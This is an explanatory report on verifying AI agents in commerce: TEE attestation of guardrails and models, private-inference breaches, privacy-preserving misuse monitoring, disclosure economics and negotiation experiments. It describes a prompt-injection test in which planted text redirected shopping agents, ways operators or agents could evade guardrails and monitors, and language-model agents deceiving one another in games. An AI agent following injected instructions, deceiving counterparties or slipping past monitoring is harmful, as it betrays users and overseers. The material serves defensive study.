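Operators may advertise a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's messages or actions and blocks those that break a rule. People who deal with the agent usually can't tell whether the guardrail ran. Jin and colleagues built a system that proves it did without revealing the agent's configuration. An open-source program that contains the guardrail starts in the TEE, which measures it. The program loads the operator's private agent, including the system prompt, only after this measurement. All the agent's inputs and responses pass through the program, which can supply a new signed document for each response.

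The hotel's operator could put the approval rule into such a program. The supplier would find the rule in the source code, and the attestation would show that this code was running. The £5,000 figure could stay in the private part, but then the supplier would know only that some limit applies.

The researchers tested the system on Amazon's cloud with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed document in 100 and the response in another 100, and the check caught every change. The guardrail and the agent ran 25% to 38% slower than without a TEE. Producing a signed document took about a tenth of a second, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The TEE also needed a larger machine, which cost 18.5 times as much ($0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104). That is about $140 a month instead of $8, which a busy trading agent could presumably earn back.

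Jin and colleagues insist that nobody should treat or advertise the proof as proof of safety. Guardrails make mistakes. Llama Guard 3, one of the two they tested, caught only 54% of unsafe exchanges, and 13% of the exchanges it passed as safe were unsafe. (These figures imply that about a fifth of the test set was unsafe, probably far more than a wholesale marketplace would see.) The guardrail's code also has to be public, so a dishonest operator can keep testing against it until something harmful gets through. A financial news agent, for example, could present a valid proof and still mislead its readers. The researchers recommend that users insist on guardrails that the wider community has tested, because few users can judge the code themselves.

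The agent might also get around the guardrail if it could run its own commands inside the TEE, so Jin and colleagues suggest letting the operator add only prompts, not executable code. The agents in the test used GPT-5.1 through an API, so the model itself ran outside the TEE. The attested program can prove that it contacted the genuine API, but users still have to trust the developer about which model replied.

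### Attesting the whole agent

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs the model inside trusted hardware. Omega uses an AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU that can both protect data during computation. Its core is the Trusted Agent Platform, which hosts many agents within one protected virtual machine. Omega's attestation covers the platform, the GPU, the model, any adapter (a small set of added weights that customises a model), the agent's code and its policy. It also covers the request and the result. Someone who checks the attestation can see which combination of parts produced the result, even if several companies supplied them.

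Measuring the platform takes 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. These parts rarely change, so Omega reuses their measurements and then measures little more than the new input and output, which takes about 0.2 seconds. Each agent turn took 7% longer on average than in ordinary virtual machines, and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter form of isolation.

Omega also restricts what an agent can do. A policy lists the permitted tools, recipients and values, and software outside the agent checks every tool call and every message to another agent against that policy. Bodea and colleagues tested this with prompt injection. In one case, the user wanted a guitar and an attacker planted text saying that guitars must always be bought in pairs. Without a policy, the five kinds of attack succeeded in 90% to 100% of cases. With a policy, none succeeded, although one kind,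 which included changing the amount of a payment, failed only because Omega asked the user to confirm. The attacks still disrupted the agents' work. The best of three models chose the right action in 99% of ordinary tasks, but under attack it did so in only 81% with a policy and 71% without one.

Omega keeps an agent's long-term memory in encrypted storage and numbers each entry using a counter that only goes up. For example, if the cloud host restores last month's version, the numbers no longer match the counter. The action log has similar protection, so an investigator could rely on it more than on a log that the operator can edit.

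Bodea and colleagues used automated proof software to verify that, if the hardware works, a successful check means a genuine Omega system produced the result. But their prototype lacked one of the design's main barriers, the hardware privilege levels that should separate agents from the platform, so their tests can't show whether those levels would keep a hostile agent out. They estimate that adding them would increase the running time by at most 0.03%.

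### What a matching fingerprint leaves open

Attestation shows which code and model ran, but not whether the model's aims are good or the agent's memory is accurate. If the hotel's operator moves everything to Omega and every fingerprint matches, the supplier knows which model wrote the bids but not whether that model is deceitful. An auditor could attach test results to the fingerprint, and a marketplace could keep a register of accepted fingerprints, but the assurance would come from the tests.

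Protected storage has the same limit. It would preserve both a harmless note and an instruction to pass every quote to a friend's firm, and it would not correct a note that was false when the agent saved it.

Even a correct answer may be about the wrong agent, because the operator could keep one agent with a clean memory for inspection and use another to bargain. To rule this out, the inspected agent has to sign its bargaining messages with a key that never leaves its TEE, and the supplier has to reject any message without that signature. If both sides' agents negotiated inside a single TEE, the same program could handle both the check and the bargaining.

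Attestation is most useful for facts visible in code, such as an approval check or a cap on the number of payments.

### How the protection has failed in use

Several companies already sell private inference, in which a model runs inside a TEE so that even the provider can't read the customer's prompts. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reviews recent problems at three of these companies.

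The breached server at Phala was unprotected because it was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, and someone had reported similar problems before. The security researcher HD Moore had planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which resells access to many providers, then disconnected three, apparently including Phala, to which it had been sending 40 to 75 billion tokens a day. Miller thinks the TEE should have stopped the exploit if Phala had used it properly. Customers can reduce this risk by having their software require a valid attestation before sending each prompt.

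At NEAR AI, the TEE worked as designed, but the software inside it was vulnerable. Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker ran malicious code by combining a flaw in a model-serving program with one in NEAR AI's own software. Stricter checks by customers would hardly have helped, because an attestation would have correctly shown that the vulnerable version was running. A company that makes an app for NEAR AI had been reviewing all of its software since July. It noticed part of the weakness in August but missed the rest.

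Venice, which resells private inference, had a flaw outside the protected machine. A researcher reported in November that Venice's servers handled a part of the exchange that determined who could read the answers. An insider, or someone who broke into those servers, could have read the answers despite the end-to-end encryption. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw.

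Miller identifies only one professional audit of this software, and he knows of no private inference provider with a bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws) that covers it. The firm zkSecurity carried out the audit in 2025 on a component that all three services rely on. Providers that use TEEs together carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so Miller considers them overrepresented among the three providers that OpenRouter disconnected. Three companies are too few, however, to show how often TEEs fail in general. Anyone who relies on a matching fingerprint should still find out who has examined the program behind it, because source code can be public without a competent person having read it.

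Researchers have also broken the hardware's protections. In autumn 2025, three papers described attacks that place a device between a server's processor and its memory, which requires physical access. *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester et al.) defeated protections on Intel and AMD processors with a device that cost about $50. *WireTap* (Seto et al.) extracted an attestation signing key from an Intel server. *TEE.fail* (Chuang et al.) extended the attack to newer DDR5 memory for under $1,000 and showed that stolen keys could also undermine the protection of NVIDIA's GPUs.

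Intel and AMD replied that they don't design these products to stop such physical attacks, which Bodea and colleagues also exclude. This may satisfy a hotel worried about remote hackers, but it is much less reassuring to the supplier if the operator owns the server, because the party being checked then has both physical access and a motive to cheat. An attestation normally identifies the type of chip that signed it but not where the chip is. One towel order is unlikely to justify opening up a server, but a single stolen key could sign for thousands of orders. The supplier is safer if the operator rents machines from a large cloud host whose data centres the operator can't enter, but the supplier then has to trust the host. In the guardrail system, the host is Amazon, which also designed the TEE.

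### Private inference at the leading developers

Larger companies are adopting the same approach. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta already run such private services, and estimates a roughly 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch one by mid-2027. Cohere has one for businesses. According to its *Security Model*, Cohere aims to prevent the owner of the computers, the supplier of the model and Cohere itself from reading prompts or responses while the model is processing them.

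OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 25 November 2026 that the company was testing Private Inference with a small group of customers. The product is in alpha and has no published price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026). Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026) explains that the model processes prompts in isolated hardware whose security others can verify independently. OpenAI introduced the wider programme at its developer conference in September.

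In a guide, Anthropic and Pattern Labs describe how such a service could work and how it could also protect the developer's secrets. The model's weights can stay encrypted until an attested program gets the key, so a developer could let its model run on someone else's computers without handing over the weights. An agent built on a commercial model could then offer an attestation that covers the model too, which the guardrail system couldn't do.

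Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a product Anthropic announced in September 2026, deals with stored data. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a business can keep the records of its use of Claude in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic doesn't promise in the announcement to hide prompts from itself while the model is processing them.

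### When overseers can't read the prompts

Hardware that hides the hotel's confidential prices from a developer can also hide fraud or hacking. Anthropic argues that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, so it isn't enough to check each exchange separately and delete it immediately. It therefore began keeping business customers' data for 30 days with Claude Fable 5. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this policy with OpenAI's plans. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found Anthropic's policy hard to accept.

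Both developers now propose that software should look for misuse without showing the content to their staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges. The content stays on the customer's systems, though OpenAI was also developing an option to store it on OpenAI's systems, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. OpenAI's staff receive the category and severity of an alert, which they can use to decide whether to act against the customer. They don't see the content unless the customer chooses to share it, for example in an appeal. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report them. Anthropic's system sends alerts straight to the customer, whose staff can review them.

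CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes industry analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who considers OpenAI's design feasible but hard to verify. He points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without remembering something, and he thinks the burden of investigation has merely moved to the customer. If the mill complained in June that the hotel's agent had misused its price, a developer that kept no content could contribute very little, so the operator would need to have kept its own records.

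Sending alerts to the customer helps when the customer is a victim, for instance of password theft, but it doesn't protect others from the customer's own misconduct. If the hotel's operator had told the agent to pass suppliers' quotes to a rival, alerting the operator wouldn't help the suppliers. The monitoring might not cover such an instruction anyway. Anthropic's examples of what it looks for are attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials.

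A more ambitious proposal is to put an overseer's monitor inside the TEE with the model. The monitor would read every prompt and release only alerts. Attestation would show customers which monitor was reading their prompts and show a regulator that nobody had switched it off. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that attested infrastructure can improve privacy and safety together. The hardware is also less of an obstacle than it was. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that early TEEs had little memory and needed purpose-built software, but newer ones can run ordinary programs.

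Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems. An innocent customer may have to give up its privacy to appeal, because nobody outside the TEE can see the exchange that caused the alert. An update changes the monitor's fingerprint, so customers who want to review each new version will delay protection against the latest attacks. It is also unclear who should see the monitor's code. Publishing it would let abusers practice evading it, just as a dishonest operator can with an open-source guardrail. But if it were secret, customers couldn't tell what it reports about them. An independent reviewer could examine the code in confidence and publish only its fingerprint. Many customers would probably accept this, but they would have to trust the reviewer.

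## What a counterparty can ask for before a deal

Today, the linen supplier's agent normally sees nothing of the hotel agent's internal state. Many agents communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that connects agents from different companies. A2A treats each agent as a black box to the others, a principle called opaque execution. According to the A2A Project's *What is A2A?*, hiding an agent's internal logic, memory and tools preserves intellectual property and improves security.

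### What agents show each other now

Google launched A2A in April 2025. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) explained that Google wanted agents to be able to work together even if they share no memory, tools or context. By August 2026, more than 150 organisations supported the protocol, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026).

An agent that uses the A2A protocol publishes an agent card, a short file at a fixed web address. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the card's contents, including the agent's name, description, provider, version and skills, and how to contact it and log in. Version 1.0 of the protocol added signed cards, which let a reader verify an agent's identity cryptographically, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*. Once two agents start a job, each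 side also sees messages, the job's status and its results. But Ghumare stresses that a client never gets the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

The linen supplier could learn from a signed card which firm runs the hotel's agent. The card wouldn't show that the hotel has authorised this order or can pay for it, because the standard fields describe the agent, not the deal. The provider also writes the description of the agent's skills, part of which Ghumare compares to product copy. So the supplier has to ask for anything else it needs.

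### When silence is noticed

Disclosure beyond the card is voluntary, but the hotel may gain little from being free to refuse, as the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) explains that their argument relies on two assumptions: the informed side can withhold evidence but can't fake it, and it can't commit in advance to what it will show. The informed side therefore shows whatever suits it best at the time. The other side knows this and draws conclusions from what is missing.

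Suppose that five sales agents deliver on time in 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of orders. An order that arrives on time is worth £1,000 to a buyer, and a late one is worth nothing. Each agent can prove its record by opening its action log. If all five refuse, buyers can't tell them apart and will pay £600, the average value. The two best agents could get £1,000 and £800 by opening their logs, so they do. But this lowers the average value of the agents that are still silent:

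| Agents still silent | What buyers pay a silent agent | Who gains by opening its log |
|---|---|---|
| All five | £600 | The 100% and 80% agents |
| 60%, 40% and 20% | £400 | The 60% agent |
| 40% and 20% | £300 | The 40% agent |
| 20% | £200 | Nobody |

Economists call this unravelling. By the end, buyers know every agent's record, although nobody was required to disclose anything. This benefits buyers and the most reliable agent. But each log also contains other people's information, and the customers named in it had no say in sharing it.

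### What stops the unravelling

If disclosure is costly, some agents may stay silent. Suppose opening a log costs an agent £250 per order, because rivals learn who its customers are. The 100% agent still opens its log, since it keeps £750 instead of the £600 it would get by staying silent. Buyers then pay silent agents £500, so the 80% agent opens its log too and keeps £550. Buyers then lower what they pay silent agents to £400. The 60% agent would keep only £350 after opening its log, so it stays silent, and no more agents open their logs.

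The outcome also depends on what buyers expect. If they offered silent agents only £300, the 60% agent would open its log for £350, and the £300 offer would then be correct. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) finds that such games can have several equilibria (outcomes in which nobody gains by changing course alone) and argues for the one with the highest price for silence. It also shows that complete unravelling can happen even when disclosure has a cost, contrary to common belief, if very bad outcomes are common enough. A buyer who thinks many silent agents are frauds will offer so little that honest agents open their logs despite the cost.

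Unravelling also stops if the other side can't tell whether an agent has anything to show. Suppose half of the agents at each level kept no usable log. Buyers would then pay a silent agent about £514. The 40% and 20% agents can hide among those with no log, but the 60% agent still does better by showing its record. Operators of most commercial models can't produce the raw text of reasoning traces, so a supplier has no reason to think badly of an operator that doesn't offer it. For the same reason, an operator with a bad record could be tempted to stop keeping logs.

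Partial proof is harder to judge. An 80% agent that proves only "at least 60%" gains nothing, because a careful buyer assumes the worst and pays £600. But an agent may be able to choose which evidence exists. Suppose a check wrongly passes a deceitful agent 20% of the time. An operator that secretly runs it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one pass. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender that commits publicly to one test but can privately run more. The sender can't get the full benefit of its commitment if it could gain by showing only some of the extra tests and the receiver is unsure enough about how many it can run. A supplier should therefore be the one to choose the check, and should have it run once, on the agent that is bargaining.

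### What it costs to show a maximum price

Unravelling assumes that somebody gains by revealing everything. A buyer usually doesn't. Suppose a buyer values a second-hand bicycle at $120 and the seller would part with it for anything above $80. A standard model of bargaining, due to John Nash, picks the price p that maximises the product of the two sides' gains,

(120 − p) × (p − 80),

which gives $100. Each side gains $20. If the seller's agent reads the buyer's memory first, it can ask for $120 and refuse to go lower. The buyer might still walk away in annoyance, but has nothing to gain from doing so. The seller ends up with the whole $40, and the buyer's gain has gone.

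The price might return to $100 if each agent could read the other's memory, but access is rarely that equal. A large marketplace seller could require access to the memory of a buyer's agent before trading, while keeping its own agent's memory private.

Ali and colleagues show that unravelling breaks down in such cases, and that a vague but true statement can help both sides. Say half of all buyers value the bicycle at $120, a quarter at $100 and a quarter at $95, and the seller makes one final offer. Its best price is $120, which earns it $40 half the time and loses the other buyers. If a buyer can prove that the bicycle is worth at most $100 to them, the seller will ask for $95, since a certain profit of $15 is better than a one-in-two chance of $20 from asking for $100. A buyer who values the bicycle at $100 then gains $5, and the seller makes a sale it would otherwise have lost.

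But anyone who can't give this proof now looks like a $120 buyer. Ali and colleagues discuss a similar problem in insurance, where voluntary disclosure can leave customers better or worse off than if nobody could disclose, depending on what insurers come to expect. They note that since 2008 US law has barred health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results, partly out of concern that customers would otherwise feel compelled to reveal them.

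### What a counterparty needs and what it merely wants

We can sort most of the facts a counterparty might ask for by whether it would still have a reason to ask if the price were already fixed. With the price of a towel fixed at £7.80, the linen supplier still needs to know that the hotel's agent is authorised to place the order, that the hotel can pay and that nobody plans to cheat it, but it no longer has any use for the hotel's £9 price ceiling.

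| Fact about the hotel's agent | Does it matter once the price is fixed? | What the supplier should get |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to place this order | Yes | Signed proof |
| Ability to pay £4,680 | Yes | A bank's confirmation or a zero-knowledge proof |
| No instruction to defraud the supplier | Yes | One answer from an agreed checker |
| Maximum price | No | Nothing |
| Reopening date | Only as a delivery date | The delivery date |
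| Other sellers' offers | No | Nothing |
| Reasoning about what to bid | No | Nothing |

The test also suggests that the supplier should check the hotel's ability to pay after they agree on a price but before it ships the towels. The answer then can't affect the price, and the supplier will find it harder to discover the hotel's limit by asking about one amount after another.

The supplier may not want the hotel to resell its towels to a competitor, whatever price the hotel pays. It doesn't need to read the hotel's plans to protect itself, because it can prohibit resale in the contract and claim damages if the hotel breaks that term. But another promise won't deter a buyer that intends to commit fraud, so the supplier has a reasonable claim to an answer about fraud that requires a search of the agent's memory, though not to the memory itself.

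Unravelling does little harm for facts in the first three rows, at least if agents disclose them in a narrow form. An agent that can't prove its authority should probably lose the sale. For the other facts, secrecy works best if everyone keeps it, because a counterparty then learns nothing from an agent's silence. A2A helps by making agents opaque by default, so a counterparty can infer very little when one doesn't show its memory.

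### Disclosure that depends on the other side

Some deals do depend on sharing secrets. Suppose the hotel and the supplier could both save money on a yearly contract by fitting deliveries to the hotel's closures and the supplier's spare capacity. Neither wants to reveal its plans first, in case the other takes the information and walks away.

In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents that can commit to disclosing private information only if the other side makes a suitable commitment in return. They assume that agents can make binding commitments, verify each other's commitments, and prove any private information they reveal. Under these assumptions, they prove a "folk theorem", a result showing that a wide range of outcomes can be stable. The agents can reach outcomes that waste none of the possible gains, as long as each expects to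 do at least as well as it would if the others punished it for refusing. In some cases, conditional disclosure makes full cooperation possible when unconditional disclosure doesn't.

In the hotel's case, each agent would commit to a program that reveals its plans if the other's program does the same. This can create a loop, because each program has to predict the other before it can act. One solution is for each program to have a small probability of revealing its plans without making a prediction, so that the chain of predictions eventually ends.

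The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but not that agents will choose it. It also relies on disclosure, which is a lot to require of companies that regard their agents as trade secrets. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) objects that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical. It proposes that each agent announce only its next action. All the agents see the proposals and decide whether to commit, and the plan binds them only if everyone agrees. The paper proves that this makes cooperation stable in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to betray the other although both do better if both cooperate. With a binding purchase order, the supplier similarly learns what the hotel will do, which is often all it needs to know, without learning the hotel's reasons.

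Even a truthful announcement can be a tactic. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) gives an example in which one player truthfully commits to a later move, which persuades a cautious opponent to change course. The first player's payoff rises from 2 to 3. The opponent's guaranteed payoff also rises, so nobody is cheated, but the first player chose what to reveal for its effect on the opponent's choice.

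Experiments don't show that transparency reliably makes agents more cooperative. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews work on games in which players can read each other's programs. Early theoretical solutions were brittle because each program cooperated only with an exact copy of itself. Later ones let a program cooperate once it could prove that the other would cooperate too. But when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) put language-model agents into such games, they saw both cooperation and deception. Reading an opponent's code can help an agent exploit it as well as decide when to trust it.

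### Inspecting an idea before buying it

The hardest case is a sale in which the secret is the product. A buyer won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay. This is Arrow's disclosure paradox, after the economist Kenneth Arrow. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, propose that AI agents negotiate such sales inside a TEE, which releases the idea only if they strike a deal. (The name combines NDA, a non-disclosure agreement, with AI.)

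Suppose an inventor has a method for making towels last longer. The method is worth £100,000 if a linen supplier invests in it and £20,000 otherwise. In the paper's basic model, a buyer who sees an idea can take it without paying. The inventor therefore reveals nothing and keeps the £20,000, and the supplier gets nothing.

With a TEE, the sale would go like this:

1. The inventor gives the method to their agent, and the supplier gives its own agent a budget. Both agents run inside the TEE.
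2. The inventor's agent shows the whole method to the supplier's agent.
3. The agents bargain over the price.
4. If both accept, the TEE releases the method to the supplier and the money to the inventor. If either refuses, it deletes everything.

If ω is the value of the idea with investment and α is the share of that value the inventor could get alone, an equal split of the gain gives a price of

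P = ω × (1 + α) / 2.

Here α is 0.2, so the price is £60,000. The inventor and the supplier are each £40,000 better off than without the TEE.

Stephenson and colleagues prefer having an agent inspect the whole idea to proving selected facts about it with cryptography. A buyer who sees proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol might buy it thinking it is a forklift, when it is actually an elephant. An agent that sees the whole product can notice things the buyer didn't think to ask about. A proof can also reveal too much. During the Second World War, learning that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends.

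### How valuable a secret the hardware can protect

Hardware can fail, and the people who run it can cheat. Stephenson and colleagues therefore split the encrypted secret among TEEs from several providers, so that at least k of them would have to collude to steal it. Say the providers have a probability q of being caught, and each loses C if they are. Stealing doesn't pay as long as

(1 − q) × ω/k ≤ q × C, or ω ≤ k × C × q / (1 − q).

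Stephenson and colleagues roughly estimate that five large providers, any three of which could recover the secret, could protect one worth up to about $1 billion. They set C, each provider's share of the future value of the market for such services, at $7.5 billion. They set q, the chance that the plot is exposed, at 4.4%, which assumes that a larger conspiracy is disproportionately easier to detect. If each provider instead had an independent 0.5% chance of exposing the plot, the limit would fall to about $340 million. They call their assumptions somewhat ad hoc.

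For an ordinary deal, the formula is more useful than the estimate. If the hotel's secrets sit on one server whose owner has a 0.5% chance of being caught, k is 1 and the limit is about 0.5% of what the owner would lose. Knowing the hotel's price ceiling could be worth £720 to the supplier, so the owner would need to have about £143,000 at stake for honesty to be more profitable. A large cloud company easily has that much at stake, but a small software firm might not. The limit also applies to the total value of everything a single breach would expose, and a server that handles thousands of deals holds far more than £720 worth of secrets.

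If an idea is worth more than the limit, the inventor in the model reveals only as much of it as the TEE can protect. Both sides still do better than with no disclosure, provided the idea can be divided.

### When the agents make mistakes

Stephenson and colleagues also allow for agents that pay the wrong amount. The seller's agent refuses offers that are too low, and the buyer's agent has a budget that limits the loss from offers that are too high. Suppose ideas are equally likely to be worth any amount up to £100,000, and the buyer's agent aims to pay 60% of each idea's value. Without a budget cap, the buyer loses money on average once the agent's errors can exceed £40,000 in either direction. A cap of £60,000 raises that threshold to £60,000.

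The cap limits losses, but every underpayment still ends the negotiation, so half the deals fail if errors are as likely to be too low as too high. Errors are also random in the model, whereas a skilled seller would try to cause them. If a seller's agent talks the buyer's agent into paying too much, the errors will all be overpayments, and the budget would be the buyer's main protection. It therefore makes sense to set a budget for each purchase and have ordinary software enforce it.

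Deletion has uses beyond the sale of ideas. Schlegel and Sun (2025) point out in *Conditional Recall* that software, unlike people, can credibly forget what it has learned. They suggest that agents could share what a deal is worth to each side without that information affecting later deals. The two bicycle agents, for example, could reveal their valuations of $120 and $80 inside a TEE and release only the agreed price of $100.

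But if the buyer knows that the agents split the difference, it can work out the seller's limit as 2 × $100 − $120 = $80, even though the TEE has deleted the conversation. Each owner also has an incentive to give its agent a false limit. Both problems shrink if the TEE picks a price at random and completes the sale only when both limits allow it. Nobody can then improve the price by lying, and a sale at $100 reveals only that the seller would take that much or less. However, some sales are lost, because if the TEE picks from $60 to $140, half of the possible prices fall outside the $80 to $120 range that both sides would accept.

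### What language models do in a protected negotiation

These models assume that an agent will reveal its secret when it is safe. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested this assumption with ten language models. Each played an inventor's agent that had to answer a question about an invention from an investor's agent. The researchers ran 2,000 trials, and another model scored each reply from 0 (nothing revealed) to 1 (everything revealed).

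| What the inventor's agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It isn't in a TEE | 0.303 |
| It is in a TEE | 0.445 |
| It is in a TEE, and the attestation check passes | 0.468 |
| It is in a TEE, and the attestation check fails | 0.091 |

All ten models revealed less when the check failed. When it passed, the results varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose to 0.640, from 0.237 with only the claim, while GPT-5.2's hardly changed. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each revealed about 71% less, even though they had received evidence that the setting was safe. An unsupported claim in the prompt raised average disclosure by nearly half. This is worrying because a dishonest counterparty could easily write one.

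No trial took place in a real TEE, and the attestation results were made up. Disclosure is also an imperfect measure of whether a model believes it is safe, and stronger models have come out since March. But the operator can avoid the problem by having ordinary software check the attestation and withhold the secret from the agent until the check passes, so that the agent has nothing to reveal to a fake TEE.

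Bottazzi and Park had earlier tried protected negotiation in Diplomacy, a board game in which players form and break alliances. They expected stronger alliances, but the agents formed fewer and weaker ones, exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly. Bottazzi and Park suspect that the agents didn't recognise the protection, and this suspicion led them to run the larger experiment.

### Claims that the other side can spot-check

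Most deals don't justify a shared TEE. In a simpler arrangement, an agent makes a few precise claims and the other side checks some of them. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) tested this with two GPT-4.1 agents, a trader that proposed deals and a risk manager that approved or rejected them. The trader could attach a short explanation and claims about its intent, risk, exposure to price changes and confidence. The risk manager checked the claims with some probability.

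The tests concentrated on deals that were within the rules but close to a limit. Without any claims, the risk manager approved at most about 9% of these. With claims, it approved more than 96%, and fewer than 1% of all approved deals broke a rule. Results were similar when it checked one randomly chosen claim instead of all four.

The experiment is stronger evidence for asking for precise claims than for asking for audits. The risk manager followed a rule to reject doubtful proposals that had no claims, so the researchers had partly built in the penalty for making none. The approval rate was also above 96% when nobody checked anything. When the risk manager checked only one claim, it never found an error, so the checks themselves can't have caught the bad deals.

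Bańka and Chudziak's own formula casts doubt on deterrence as well. Suppose a false claim gains the trader V if it works and costs L if the risk manager detects it, which happens with probability p. Ignoring the cost of writing the claim, lying doesn't pay if

p × (V + L) ≥ V.

In the test with the strongest temptation, V was 2 and L was 1, so detection would have had to reach 67% to deter a purely selfish trader. The risk manager audited only 30% of proposals, so such a trader would have lied, yet only 0.4% of approved deals broke a rule. GPT-4.1 may have been more honest or more cautious than that trader, but a counterparty can't rely on this in an agent it doesn't know.

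Bańka and Chudziak didn't test agents that exchange unrestricted reasoning, so their results don't show that reading a raw trace would help. Reading one could even be dangerous, because the linen supplier would probably have its own model read the trace, and a hostile operator could plant instructions for that model in the text.

The formula can still help the supplier set a penalty. Suppose the hotel would gain £468 by falsely claiming that it doesn't intend to dispute the invoice, and an independent checker examines 5% of such claims and detects every lie among them. The penalty would have to be at least £8,892 to remove the incentive to lie, which is nearly twice the value of the order. A small hotel might refuse to risk that much on a towel order. If the checker examined half of the claims, a penalty of £468 would be enough.

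## What a platform can require of the agents it admits

If one linen supplier demands to see too much, the hotel can buy its towels from another. It can't as easily leave the marketplace where most suppliers trade, so it will probably accept whatever terms the marketplace sets. Those terms also apply to every other agent there.

A marketplace sees many more deals than any single trader. Suppose an agent cheats in one deal out of 100. A supplier that sells to it five times a year has about a 5% chance of being cheated, and one bad deal wouldn't reveal a pattern. A marketplace that hosts 2,000 of the agent's deals could receive about 20 complaints. The marketplace is therefore in a good position to exclude dishonest agents, provided it can recognise the same agent each time.

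But information becomes more valuable when one company collects it from everyone. The hotel's £9 ceiling is worth up to £720 to the supplier, so the ceilings behind 10,000 similar orders could be worth up to £7.2 million, especially to a marketplace that sells its own towels. A useful test of a platform's requirement is whether a marketplace that sold nothing itself would still need the information. It would need to know which agents post false reviews, but it would have little honest use for price ceilings.

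### Declaring that a visitor is an agent

The least intrusive requirement is that an agent identify itself as software. An agent could do this in the user-agent string, a line of text that browsers send to websites and that normally names the browser. A marketplace could then limit how fast agents search, ask for confirmation before a large purchase or refuse reviews written by software. A dishonest operator can omit the declaration, so the rule mainly identifies agents whose operators are willing to comply.

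The declaration reveals only one fact about the agent, but it also makes the agent easy to block. This is central to Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for its user. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), Perplexity chose not to send a string that would have announced the Assistant and let Amazon block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first blocked the agent.

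### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store. In October 2025, a lawyer for Amazon accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*), and Amazon sued a few days later. In its complaint, quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon argues that agents can act inside customers' password-protected accounts and must identify themselves so that it can keep those customers safe.

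Perplexity has accused Amazon of using its market dominance to stifle competition, as Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports. According to MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban*, it also argues that customers who shop through Comet are no different from those who use Apple's Safari browser, and that Comet customers authorised the agent to use their accounts.

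The courts have so far considered the narrower question of whether Perplexity accesses Amazon's computers when its Assistant uses Amazon's store through a user's browser. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's. Instead, the Assistant sends them screenshots of what the user's browser displays and receives instructions. Perplexity deletes the screenshots within 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*. Amazon argued that Perplexity was accessing its store because Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant.

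A district court accepted this in March 2026 and barred the Assistant from Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, put that order on hold and then cancelled it on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the user accesses Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. He also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued, for example, that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon.

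Smith limited the ruling to the facts before the court and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Rijo (2026) stresses in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the ruling concerns agents that run on a shopper's own machine. The hotel's agent runs on computers its operator rents and contacts the marketplace directly, so the operator might not have the same defence.

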